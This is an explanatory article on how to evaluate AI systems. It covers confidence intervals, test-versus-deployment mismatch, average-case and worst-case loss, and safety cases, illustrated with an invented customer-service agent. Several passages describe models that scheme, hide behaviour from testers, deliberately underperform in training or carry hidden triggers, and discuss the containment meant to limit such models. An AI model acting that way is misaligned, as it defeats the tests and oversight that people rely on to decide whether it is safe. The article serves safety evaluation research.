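# Evaluating AI Systems for Deployment: Representative Tests, Joint Metrics, and Average-Case and Worst-Case Claims

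## What an evaluation estimates

AI evaluation means running an AI system on a set of tasks, scoring the results, and using the scores to judge how the system will perform elsewhere. For example, a company might test a customer-service system on a few hundred old requests to estimate how well it will handle next month's requests. Developers evaluate language models (programs that generate text in reply to text) before releasing them. Companies evaluate the products they build on those models, and governments and outside testers evaluate both for safety.

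A test result is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, describes it as a noisy estimate of a population quantity and distinguishes it from that quantity. Much published work has not made this distinction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that question-and-answer tests of language models still largely lacked error bars, and that the industry tended to print the best score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead.

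### Systems, runs and metrics

Companies rarely deploy a language model on its own. They often deploy an *agent*, a language model that can also take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent are its *scaffold*. Two companies can build different scaffolds around the same model and end up with systems that fail in different places. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also count memory, human oversight and links to other systems as parts of the deployed system. They want evidence from the exact configuration that goes into use, so whoever changes a prompt, a tool or a policy should retest whatever the change affects. By that standard, a developer's published score for a model is only indirect evidence about a product built on it.

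A *run* is one attempt by a system at one task under stated conditions. The conditions are everything besides the task that could change the outcome: the wording of the instructions, the model's randomness setting, whether the order database responds in time, how many messages came before. A *metric* is a rule that turns the record of a run into a number, such as 1 if the system resolved the request and 0 if it did not, or the dollars the run cost. Metrics are usually chosen with too little care. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A metric that counted every conversation closed without a human agent as a success could have counted that one.

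The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs and operating conditions in a system's actual use, including how often each occurs. The *test sample* is the set of inputs and conditions used to evaluate the system. Problems arise when a reader treats a score on the test sample as the score under the deployment distribution.

### The average as a formula

People who ask how well a system performs usually have an average in mind:

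$$\mu_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D}\big[\,m(S,x,c)\,\big]$$

Here $S$ is the system, scaffold included; $x$ is an input, such as one customer's request; $c$ stands for the conditions; and $D$ is the deployment distribution. The notation $(x,c)\sim D$ means drawing an input together with its conditions, each pair as often as it occurs in use. The metric's value on the resulting run is $m(S,x,c)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$, for expected value, means the average over all such draws and also over the randomness inside a run, since a language model can respond differently to the same input twice. The result, $\mu_D(S)$, is the average score the system would have if someone could score every use. Over a finite list of possibilities it is a weighted sum,

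$$\mu_D(S) = \sum_{x,c} p_D(x,c)\,\bar m(S,x,c),$$

where $p_D(x,c)$ is the share of uses that have input $x$ and conditions $c$, and $\bar m$ is the system's average score over repeated runs on that pair.

Inputs and conditions go inside one expectation because they can depend on each other. Suppose that half of all requests are hard, that the order database is slow for half of all requests, and that the system succeeds 45% of the time when both problems occur together and 95% of the time otherwise. If half of requests are hard at every time of day, both problems affect a quarter of requests and the average success rate is $0.75 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 45\% = 82.5\%$. If the hard requests all arrive in the busy hours when the database is slow, both problems affect half of requests and the average falls to 70%. A tester who knew only that each problem affects half of requests could not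 tell which average applied.

This is an average-case quantity, and a representative sample can estimate it. Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that to assess worst-case behaviour, testers must also search edge cases for misbehaviour.

Nobody can score every use, so a tester takes $n$ runs and averages their scores $m_1,\dots,m_n$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for $\hat\mu$ to support a conclusion about an expected value. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the items must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough items for the required precision. They add that weaker versions can suffice, depending on the inference. The conditions do not require the test distribution to match the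 deployment distribution, so an evaluation can meet all three and still give an accurate estimate of the average over the wrong population.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to account for the chance involved in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Deployment performance is a third quantity, unless the questions "similar to those in the benchmark" are the ones that users send.

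### Sampling error

Even a perfectly representative draw gives an average somewhat above or below $\mu_D(S)$, by luck. That gap is *sampling error*. The *standard error* measures its typical size: it is the standard deviation that $\hat\mu$ would show if the tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh random samples. For a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, Miller gives the usual estimate, and from it the 95% interval:

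$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu\,(1-\hat\mu)}{n}}, \qquad \hat\mu \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

For a metric such as cost, the variance of the scores takes the place of $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)$.

Suppose a tester draws 400 requests at random from the deployment distribution and the system resolves 340 of them. Then $\hat\mu = 0.85$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 400} \approx 0.018$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true average. Because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. With 1,600 runs and the same success rate, the interval would run from 83.3% to 86.7%.

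The formula is valid only if the runs are independent, and often they are not. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the interval from the plain formula was about a third as wide as it should have been. The same problem arises in customer service, where twenty complaints about one lost shipment carry much less information than twenty unrelated ones.

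Grading adds its own error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the sources of variance in scores on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences among the three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the way those differences varied by item accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. If a tester uses only one grader, the standard error does not reflect the variance due to graders, and extra runs will not average out that grader's leniency.

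### Mismatch between test and use

More runs do not correct the error from a test sample that differs from the deployment distribution either. Suppose the 400 requests in the earlier example were all in English, while one in five deployment requests is in another language. If the system's true success rate is 85% in English and 60% in the other languages, its average in deployment is $0.8 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 80\%$, which is below the interval of 81.5% to 88.5%. Testing 40,000 English requests would narrow the interval to 84.7% to 85.3%, but its center would still be five points too high. The bias and standard error combine as $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$, so a hundred times as much testing reduces the typical total error only from 5.3 points to 5.0.

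Survey researchers have seen this happen on a large scale. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people that followed standard survey practice was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues split the error of a sample average into three factors:

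$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \hat\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The left side is the sample average minus the population average. On the right, $\hat\rho$ is the correlation between a response's value and whether it gets into the sample, $N$ and $n$ are the sizes of the population and the sample, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the values in the population. The square root falls as $n$ grows, but if the sample grows through the same skewed recruitment, the correlation rises enough to offset this, and the bias stays the same until the sample includes a large part of the population. They estimate that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

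Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with AI conversations. They drew samples from 68,371 language model responses, each with a satisfaction rating from the user who received it. Responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. This skew is realistic because conversations in a live service often reach human reviewers through a complaint or a flag. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

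The correlation behind this was only 0.029 when the sample was 5% of the population. With that correlation, the formula of Bradley and colleagues gives a shift in the average of $0.029 \times \sqrt{0.95/0.05} \approx 0.13$ standard deviations. A random sample of the same size, about 3,400 responses, would have a standard error of about 0.017 standard deviations, so a 95% interval would extend 1.96 times that, or about 0.033, on either side of the average. The bias is nearly four times as large as that margin, and it can't be detected from the sampled scores. Kawano and colleagues stress that the labels alone are not enough to determine how the selection worked or whether a correction for it succeeded.

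Test data can differ from the data a system meets in deployment because different people produced it or because it was collected earlier. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early NIST handwriting recognition competition in which census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the test samples. Systems with under 1% error on held-out samples from the training distribution did substantially worse on the students' writing. For language models, Thomas et al. worry more about time, since deployment always comes after the test data is collected. In their experiments with 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, older evaluations were worse at predicting later performance.

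### From one score to several

The practice of reporting a single accuracy figure comes largely from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted the Common Task Framework in the 1980s. Researchers worked on a shared problem with public training data, and their systems were ranked by their scores on unseen data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces today's benchmarks to this framework and defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community adopts to compare methods. Most language benchmarks still centred on accuracy in 2022, when Liang, Bommasani and colleagues published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They scored 30 models on accuracy and six other metrics across 16 core scenarios, covering 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and metric.

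Several metrics are more informative than one partly because they interact. Metrics are *coupled* when a change to a system that affects one tends to affect the others, so a developer can improve one at the expense of another. Success and cost are coupled, for example, because an agent that checks its work and retries will usually resolve more requests but cost more on each. Whether two metrics improve together or trade off can vary by task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, Liang and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between a model's confidence and how often it was right. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy and calibration improved together. Liang and colleagues wanted each metric measured in the same scenarios so that such trade-offs would be visible.

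### A customer-service example

Suppose a company has to choose between two systems, A and B, for a customer-service agent that handles 1,000,000 requests a month. The requests include simple ones, such as a question about a delivery date, complex ones, such as a change to an order that touches several records, and disputed ones, in which the customer contests a charge or a refusal. A run is a success if the system resolves the request correctly under the company's rules. The cost is what the company pays for the model and tools on that request, excluding any later expense from a failure. The company and all the figures are invented.

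| Type of request | Share of requests in use | Requests in the test | A: success | A: cost per request | B: success | B: cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 300 | 96% | $0.05 | 90% | $0.08 |
| Complex | 25% | 300 | 80% | $0.20 | 88% | $0.24 |
| Disputed | 5% | 300 | 40% | $0.60 | 70% | $0.50 |

The success rates and costs come from a test in which each system ran once on each request. The company included equal numbers of each request type so that it would have enough disputed requests to learn from. As a result, a plain average over the test runs would estimate performance on an equal mix of request types, which the company never receives.

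## What average-case and worst-case results let you conclude

An evaluator has to decide which claim the result must support before choosing any test inputs. The company in the customer-service example might want to claim that system A will resolve more requests next month than system B, that A serves every type of customer acceptably, or that A can never make a refund error large enough to threaten the business. These claims need different evidence. Testing on several hundred ordinary requests would help a lot in supporting the first claim but provide almost no evidence for the third.

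### Four ways to summarize losses

The *loss* of a run, written $\ell(S,x,c)$, is zero when nothing goes wrong and larger when the outcome is worse. It can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or it can be the dollars that a mistake costs. An evaluator can summarize the losses of a system $S$ by their mean, by the mean in the worst group, by a quantile, or by their maximum:

$$\text{Mean:}\quad \mu_D(S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D}\big[\ell(S,x,c)\big]$$

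$$\text{Worst group:}\quad W_{\mathcal G}(S)=\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D}\big[\ell(S,x,c)\,\big|\,x\in g\big]$$

$$\text{Quantile:}\quad Q_\alpha(S)=\min\big\{t:\Pr\nolimits_{(x,c)\sim D}\big[\ell(S,x,c)\le t\big]\ge\alpha\big\}$$

$$\text{Maximum:}\quad M_R(S)=\max_{(x,c)\in R}\ \ell(S,x,c)$$

The mean is the average from the previous section, with loss as the metric. For the worst-group figure, the evaluator lists groups of inputs, $\mathcal G$, and reports the highest mean loss of any group. The quantile is the smallest $t$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of uses have a loss of at most $t$. The maximum is the highest loss over a set $R$ of allowed inputs and conditions, regardless of how often they occur.

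| Summary | Claim it supports | Decision it suits | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | An average use loses about this much | Budgeting, or choosing between systems whose mistakes are affordable | The test sample does not represent deployment |
| Worst group | No listed group has a higher average loss | Whether every type of user gets acceptable service | A badly served subgroup sits inside a listed group |
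| Quantile | At most a share $1-\alpha$ of uses lose more than this | Service guarantees and reserve funds | The test has too few runs in the tail, or losses in use follow a different distribution |
| Maximum | No allowed input causes a larger loss | Whether to permit an action whose failure would be unaffordable | An input from outside $R$ arrives, or the evaluator's search missed a worse one |

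Which system looks better can depend on whether you compare mean loss or worst-group loss. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, system A's mean loss in deployment is $0.70\times4\%+0.25\times20\%+0.05\times60\%=10.8\%$, slightly better than B's 11.5%. But A's worst-group loss is 60%, on disputed requests, while B's is 30%. Worst-group loss also depends on how requests are grouped. If the company had put disputed and complex requests together, A's worst-group loss would have been 26.7%, which would have hidden the fact that A fails most customers who contest a charge.

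Quantiles have a different limitation, in that they do not measure how large the losses above them are. Suppose a system makes no refund error on 98% of requests, a \$20 error on 1.5% and a \$400 error on 0.5%. The mean loss is \$2.30 and the 99% quantile is \$20. If the \$400 errors became \$40,000 errors, the mean would rise to \$200.30 and the 99% quantile would still be \$20. A test of 400 requests would contain about two of these large errors, so the tester would also know very little about their size.

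Language models generate text partly at random and give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a strict worst-case claim would have to cover nearly every possible response. Evaluators often look instead for a limit on the probability of a bad response to each input.

An evaluation that uses hostile inputs can still be average-case. If a tester writes 1,000 attack prompts and 30 succeed, the 3% success rate is an average over that tester's prompts. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that researchers can set out to show that a hazard is absent and still report only average performance under attack.

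### Failure rates and severity

Suppose a company's system always fails on one input and no others, and that input makes up one in a million requests. The mean failure rate is one in a million whether the failure costs a dollar or bankrupts the company. At a million requests a month, the company should expect the failure about once a month.

Measuring the loss in dollars helps, but only partly. For any loss that is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often large losses can occur:

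$$\Pr[\ell\ge t]\le\frac{\mu_D(S)}{t}$$

With a true mean loss of \$2.30, at most 0.23% of requests can lose \$1,000 or more. The mean would also be \$2.30 if one request in a million lost \$2.3 million and the rest lost nothing. The 0.23% bound depends on the true mean, which the tester doesn't know. A random test of 400 requests would miss the one-in-a-million loss 99.96% of the time, and the sample average would then exclude it.

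Reiter considers a medical language model unacceptable if 99.9% of its outputs are good and 0.1% are harmful. This seems right if the harm is serious. Out of a million answers, a thousand would be harmful, and a thousand overdoses are far worse than a thousand needless appointments. Once somebody has judged the severity, the average failure rate is enough to reject this model without searching for the worst case.

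### Finding a failure and finding none

If a tester discovers wording that makes the agent send one customer's refund to another customer's card, the failure is possible, and the maximum loss is at least the size of that refund. The discovery does not show how often this will happen. The tester wrote the message in order to break the system, and it may be that no customer would ever write anything like it. (How well adversarial test sets predict real failure rates is an empirical question.)

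A search that finds no failures supports only the even narrower claim that this method, with this budget and these allowed inputs, did not find one. Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that for any finite set of tests, some policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. The proof constructs such a policy by placing a hidden trigger outside the tested inputs.

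The theorem rules out certainty, but test results are still useful because Yao builds the bad policy around a known set of tests. If the tester draws inputs at random after the system is final, a system that fails on 1% of requests has less than a 2% chance of passing 400 tests. Random testing can still miss failures that are too rare to turn up in the sample, and systems that behave differently when they are under test.

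How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $d$ be the probability that it would have found a failure if the system were unsafe, and assume that it never raises a false alarm about a safe system. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{nothing found})}=\frac{1}{1-d}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

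When a search finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of five if the search would detect 80% of unsafe systems, but by a factor of only 1.11 if it would detect 10%. Testers rarely know this detection rate, $d$. They can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones that arise in training.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind had tested the model for stealth and for awareness of its own situation. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more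 expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. They declined to put numbers on the comparison because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap.

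Models that hide bad behavior from testers make this worse. If an unsafe model can hide it from every test, then $d$ is zero and a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. Navaie goes further and suggests that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. Under the formula, that would be true only if deceptive models passed more often than safe ones, which could happen if safe models make mistakes on the test that deceptive ones take care to avoid.

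Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores methods for estimating the probability of a rare catastrophic event without finding any input that triggers it.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an average is good enough depends on how much damage a few bad decisions can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) applied this idea to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over long periods matters. These periods are much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

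Averages suffice in this setting because mistakes are correctable. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep retraining it on the decisions that actually come up, and the total cost of the bad period is small. Christiano formalizes this for a system that makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that any one output can make to total value, assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. The low-stakes goal is a total value within

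$$O\big(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}\big)$$

of what an aligned system would achieve, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Dividing by $T$ shows that this allowance per decision is proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so it halves when the number of decisions quadruples.

The product $\rho k$ is the total damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if this is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose the customer-service company caps refunds at \$200 and handles about 33,300 requests a day. If the company needs a day to notice and fix a fault, the system could lose up to \$6.7 million before then. If it needs an hour, the figure is about \$280,000. The refund cap is the same in both cases, so a company can lower its stakes by reacting faster as well as by capping what each decision can cost.

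The bound has been proved only for convex losses, a mathematically well-behaved class that excludes the training of neural networks. Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people, since either could leave no chance to retrain them.

In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreversible damage that later good behavior does not make up for. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore say in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that good average-case performance is the goal when no single action is catastrophic, but that avoiding worst-case failures becomes important when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

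Navaie argues that AI safety and alignment research belongs in the high-stakes category because the potential losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare events account for much of the total harm. The mean is therefore a poor summary of that harm. On this view, the 0.1% of cases a model failed are more informative than its 99.9% score, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. But in a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

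Yao's argument depends on who or what selects the inputs. Programmers use the sorting method Quicksort, even though it is very slow on certain orderings, because those orderings rarely come up by chance. Yao thinks this reasoning fails for highly capable AI, since a capable system with the wrong aims will look for edge cases and exploit them. It also fails against human attackers, since someone who knows how a program implements Quicksort can send it the slow orderings on purpose. High average skill does not protect a system from such attacks. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero have proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

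This is a good argument against relying on past frequencies when something is selecting inputs to cause failure. Yao also concludes that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible, which is much less useful for deciding what to deploy. Yao assumes that a safe system must come with proof that no possible input leads to catastrophe, a standard no hospital or airline could meet for its staff.

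### The case for frequencies

Worst-case results can misdirect effort if nobody estimates how often each failure occurs. Suppose a tester finds two faults in the customer-service agent. One causes a \$10,000 loss in one request in ten million, and the other causes a \$5 loss in 2% of requests. At a million requests a month, the rare fault costs an average of \$1,000 a month and the common one costs \$100,000. A team that fixed faults in order of worst outcome would start with the rare one, even though its average monthly cost is a hundredth of the other's.

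Judging systems by the maximum can also rule out useful ones. If $R$ is wide enough, almost every system has some input on which it does something terrible, and so do the human employees it would replace. A rule that rejects any system with a possible catastrophic failure would then reject all of them, including the current arrangement, so it wouldn't help in choosing the least dangerous option.

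Even Yao's standard for acceptable risk depends on frequencies. It comes from the F-N curve, a tool from risk analysis that limits how often ($F$) an event that kills $N$ people may occur:

$$F\times N^{a}\le b$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $a$ is at least 1. With $a=1$, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer, and with $a=2$ it has to be ten thousand times rarer. Applying this limit to a discovered failure requires an estimate of how often it will happen. Yao also assumes a failure rate when calculating that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days.

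But ranking faults by expected cost is reasonable only when people trigger them by accident and the losses are recoverable. The \$10,000 fault looked unimportant because customers almost never triggered it by accident, but that frequency can change. If the fault pays out money and somebody posts the trick online, fifty people might use it the next month, at a cost of \$500,000. Expected cost is also a bad guide when a single loss would end the business or kill people, since there may be no later months over which to average.

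Average-case and worst-case evaluation can be combined. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, proposes dividing possible situations into regions and estimating how often each arises in practice and how severe a failure there would be. Testers would then choose scenarios that cover both frequent workflows and rare, high-impact failures. The paper offers this as a design principle and gives no fixed formula for weighing frequency against severity.

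Another way to combine average-case and worst-case results is to use them for different behaviors. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes from Christiano the idea that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and also achieves high reward on average. The company could list a few rules the model must always follow, such as never showing one customer's records to another, and judge everything else by averages. This keeps the worst-case work small enough to be feasible, but it depends on someone having identified the right rules.

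### Many small failures

Suppose the agent overcharges every customer by 40 cents. In this case, the average loss is a more protective measure than the maximum loss. A search for expensive errors would miss the problem because each error is only 40 cents, but at a million requests a month, the overcharges total \$400,000. A representative sample of a few dozen requests would reveal the problem, provided somebody checks the charges.

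Christiano describes a harder case, in which there are so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still cause huge trouble if people did not understand what it was doing. The situation could deteriorate gradually, without anyone recognizing any single step as harmful. Averaging over runs would not reveal the harm, because no metric would register it.

It also matters whether small failures happen together. A 1% failure rate could mean that each request fails independently, and the company sees about 10,000 failures every month, give or take a few hundred. It could also mean that every month has a 1% chance of a bad update that makes all one million requests fail. The mean loss per request is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to measure the total loss for each month and look at the tail of that distribution. Barrett and colleagues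 argue that failures of AI systems are more likely to be correlated than those of human employees, and that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale.

Ordinary software has already failed like this. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than \$460 million. The average loss was about \$115 an order, so in Christiano's terms, the stakes were high mainly because so many orders went out before anyone stopped them.

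### Claims in a safety case

Companies and regulators increasingly want test results as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and explains how the evidence supports each, so a reader can check, for example, whether the only evidence for a worst-case claim is an average. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and classifies the claims and arguments in them.

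An *absolute* claim is an outright claim of acceptable safety. Lee and colleagues give the example that a system is acceptably safe for summarizing documents within approved business environments. No test can confirm this directly, because "acceptably" doesn't specify a number. They treat such a claim as a placeholder for more specific ones.

A *threshold* claim is that the risk is below a stated limit $\tau$. To support such a claim about a mean failure rate, the evaluator needs the upper end of the confidence interval to be below $\tau$. In the previous section's test, where a system failed 60 of 400 random requests, the interval for the failure rate ran from 11.5% to 18.5%. This supports a claim that the rate is below 20% but not a claim that it is below 16%, even though the estimate was 15%. A threshold claim about the worst group or the maximum needs separate evidence, and so does the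 judgment that $\tau$ is low enough.

A *comparative* claim says that a system is no worse than some baseline, such as the version already in use. It is useful when nobody can say how safe a system must be, and it requires an upper confidence limit on $\mu_D(\text{new})-\mu_D(\text{old})$ below an agreed margin. But the baseline may be unsafe, and small allowances add up. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, eight updates could make the system four points worse even if every comparative claim is true. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often don't state what assurance the baseline system had, or don't set a quantitative threshold.

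Any of these claims can include restrictions on use, which shrink the set $R$. Some restrictions support a worst-case claim better than testing could. If the company's payment software rejects every refund above \$200, then no message can produce a larger one, whatever the language model does. The company can verify this by checking the payment code, which is much easier than searching all possible conversations. The cap does not limit how many wrong refunds the agent might issue.

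Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how an average error rate could support a safety claim about a very capable system. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside the company that built it. Its developers train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The argument has four steps:

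1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above $\varepsilon$.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

The first three steps concern averages, and the fourth connects them to safety. Buhl and colleagues defend the fourth step by restricting the deployment. For a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, the copy that runs experiments works in a data center with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. Without such restrictions, even a very small $\varepsilon$ might allow the one action that does the damage. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument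 of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately holding back during training.

DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's inability to do harm. According to Barrett and colleagues, one of its premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do so. Their counterexamples were Knight Capital and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they set their own minimum of losses above \$1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike update meets it, with estimated losses of \$2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital does not, so the objection depends on the CrowdStrike example.

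The reviewers also tried to work out how strong the evidence needed to be. They considered how severe the harm could be, how much exposure to it the deployment would create, and whether people could control the situation once something went wrong. Exposure was hard to judge because DeepMind had described the use only as "internal deployment". This could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

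## Drawing test inputs from real use

To estimate average performance, an evaluator would ideally test on a random sample from the deployment distribution. This is impossible before release because users haven't sent the new system any requests yet. Evaluators instead use logs of conversations with an earlier system, public collections of chats, existing benchmarks, and cases that people or language models write for the test.

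| Source of inputs | Coverage | Representativeness | Privacy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Anything users do often enough to turn up in the sample | The best available for an existing product, if use stays similar | Real people's messages, which call for consent and the removal of identifying details | Only the company that runs the service |
| Public chat data | Broad, but often old and short on tasks that use tools | Depends on who contributed, and when | Contributors must agree to publication | Anyone |
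| Existing benchmarks | The skills or harms that the designers chose | Usually unknown | Rarely a problem | Often anyone, including developers who might train on them |
| Written and synthetic cases | Anything the writer thinks of, including events too rare for logs | None by default, since the writer decides how often each case appears | Rarely a problem | Anyone with the time to write them |

If the customer-service company drew 900 past requests at random from its logs, it would get about 630 simple, 225 complex and 45 disputed ones. This sample would match the mix the company serves, but a success rate of 40% on 45 disputed requests would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way, compared with 5.5 points for the 300 disputed requests in the company's test.

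Logs are representative only if the sampling ignores how each conversation went. Developers often instead collect conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is one such set, and OpenAI publishes the results in its *system cards*, the safety reports released with its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on this set with real use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassing content on 21.0% of the set's harassment prompts and in 0.063% of its replies to users, a more than 300-fold difference. A set of difficult prompts can also miss changes in real use. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, yet the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

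Difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under pressure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, recommends targeted tests for rare but severe harms and replayed conversations for harms common enough to appear in traffic. It also notes that targeted tests need new prompts for each harm, while a company can build the software for replaying conversations once and reuse it.

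### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Deployment simulation* means replaying the openings of real past conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps for a candidate model $X$ and an already deployed model $Y$:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
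2. Have $X$ write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for types of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a *grader* for each type of misbehavior, meaning a language model with set instructions for labeling it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and compare.

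If $r_c(X\to Y)$ is the rate of misbehavior $c$ when $X$ continues conversations from $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ is the rate when people actually use $X$, then the forecast is

$$r_c(X)\approx r_c(X\to Y).$$

Freezing the graders makes the forecast checkable, since a grader that became stricter after release would make an accurate forecast look wrong. But the comparison can't reveal errors that the grader makes both times. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates. OpenAI had validated its graders separately for earlier system cards.

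The method regenerates only one reply because the rest of the logged conversation no longer fits the new reply. If the old model asked a customer for an order number and the new one offers a refund, the customer's next logged message, "It's 48213", makes no sense. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. For the customer-service company, a single reply would be enough to estimate how often an agent promises a refund that the rules don't allow, but it would often be too little to tell whether the agent resolved the request, which might take six messages and a change to the order database.

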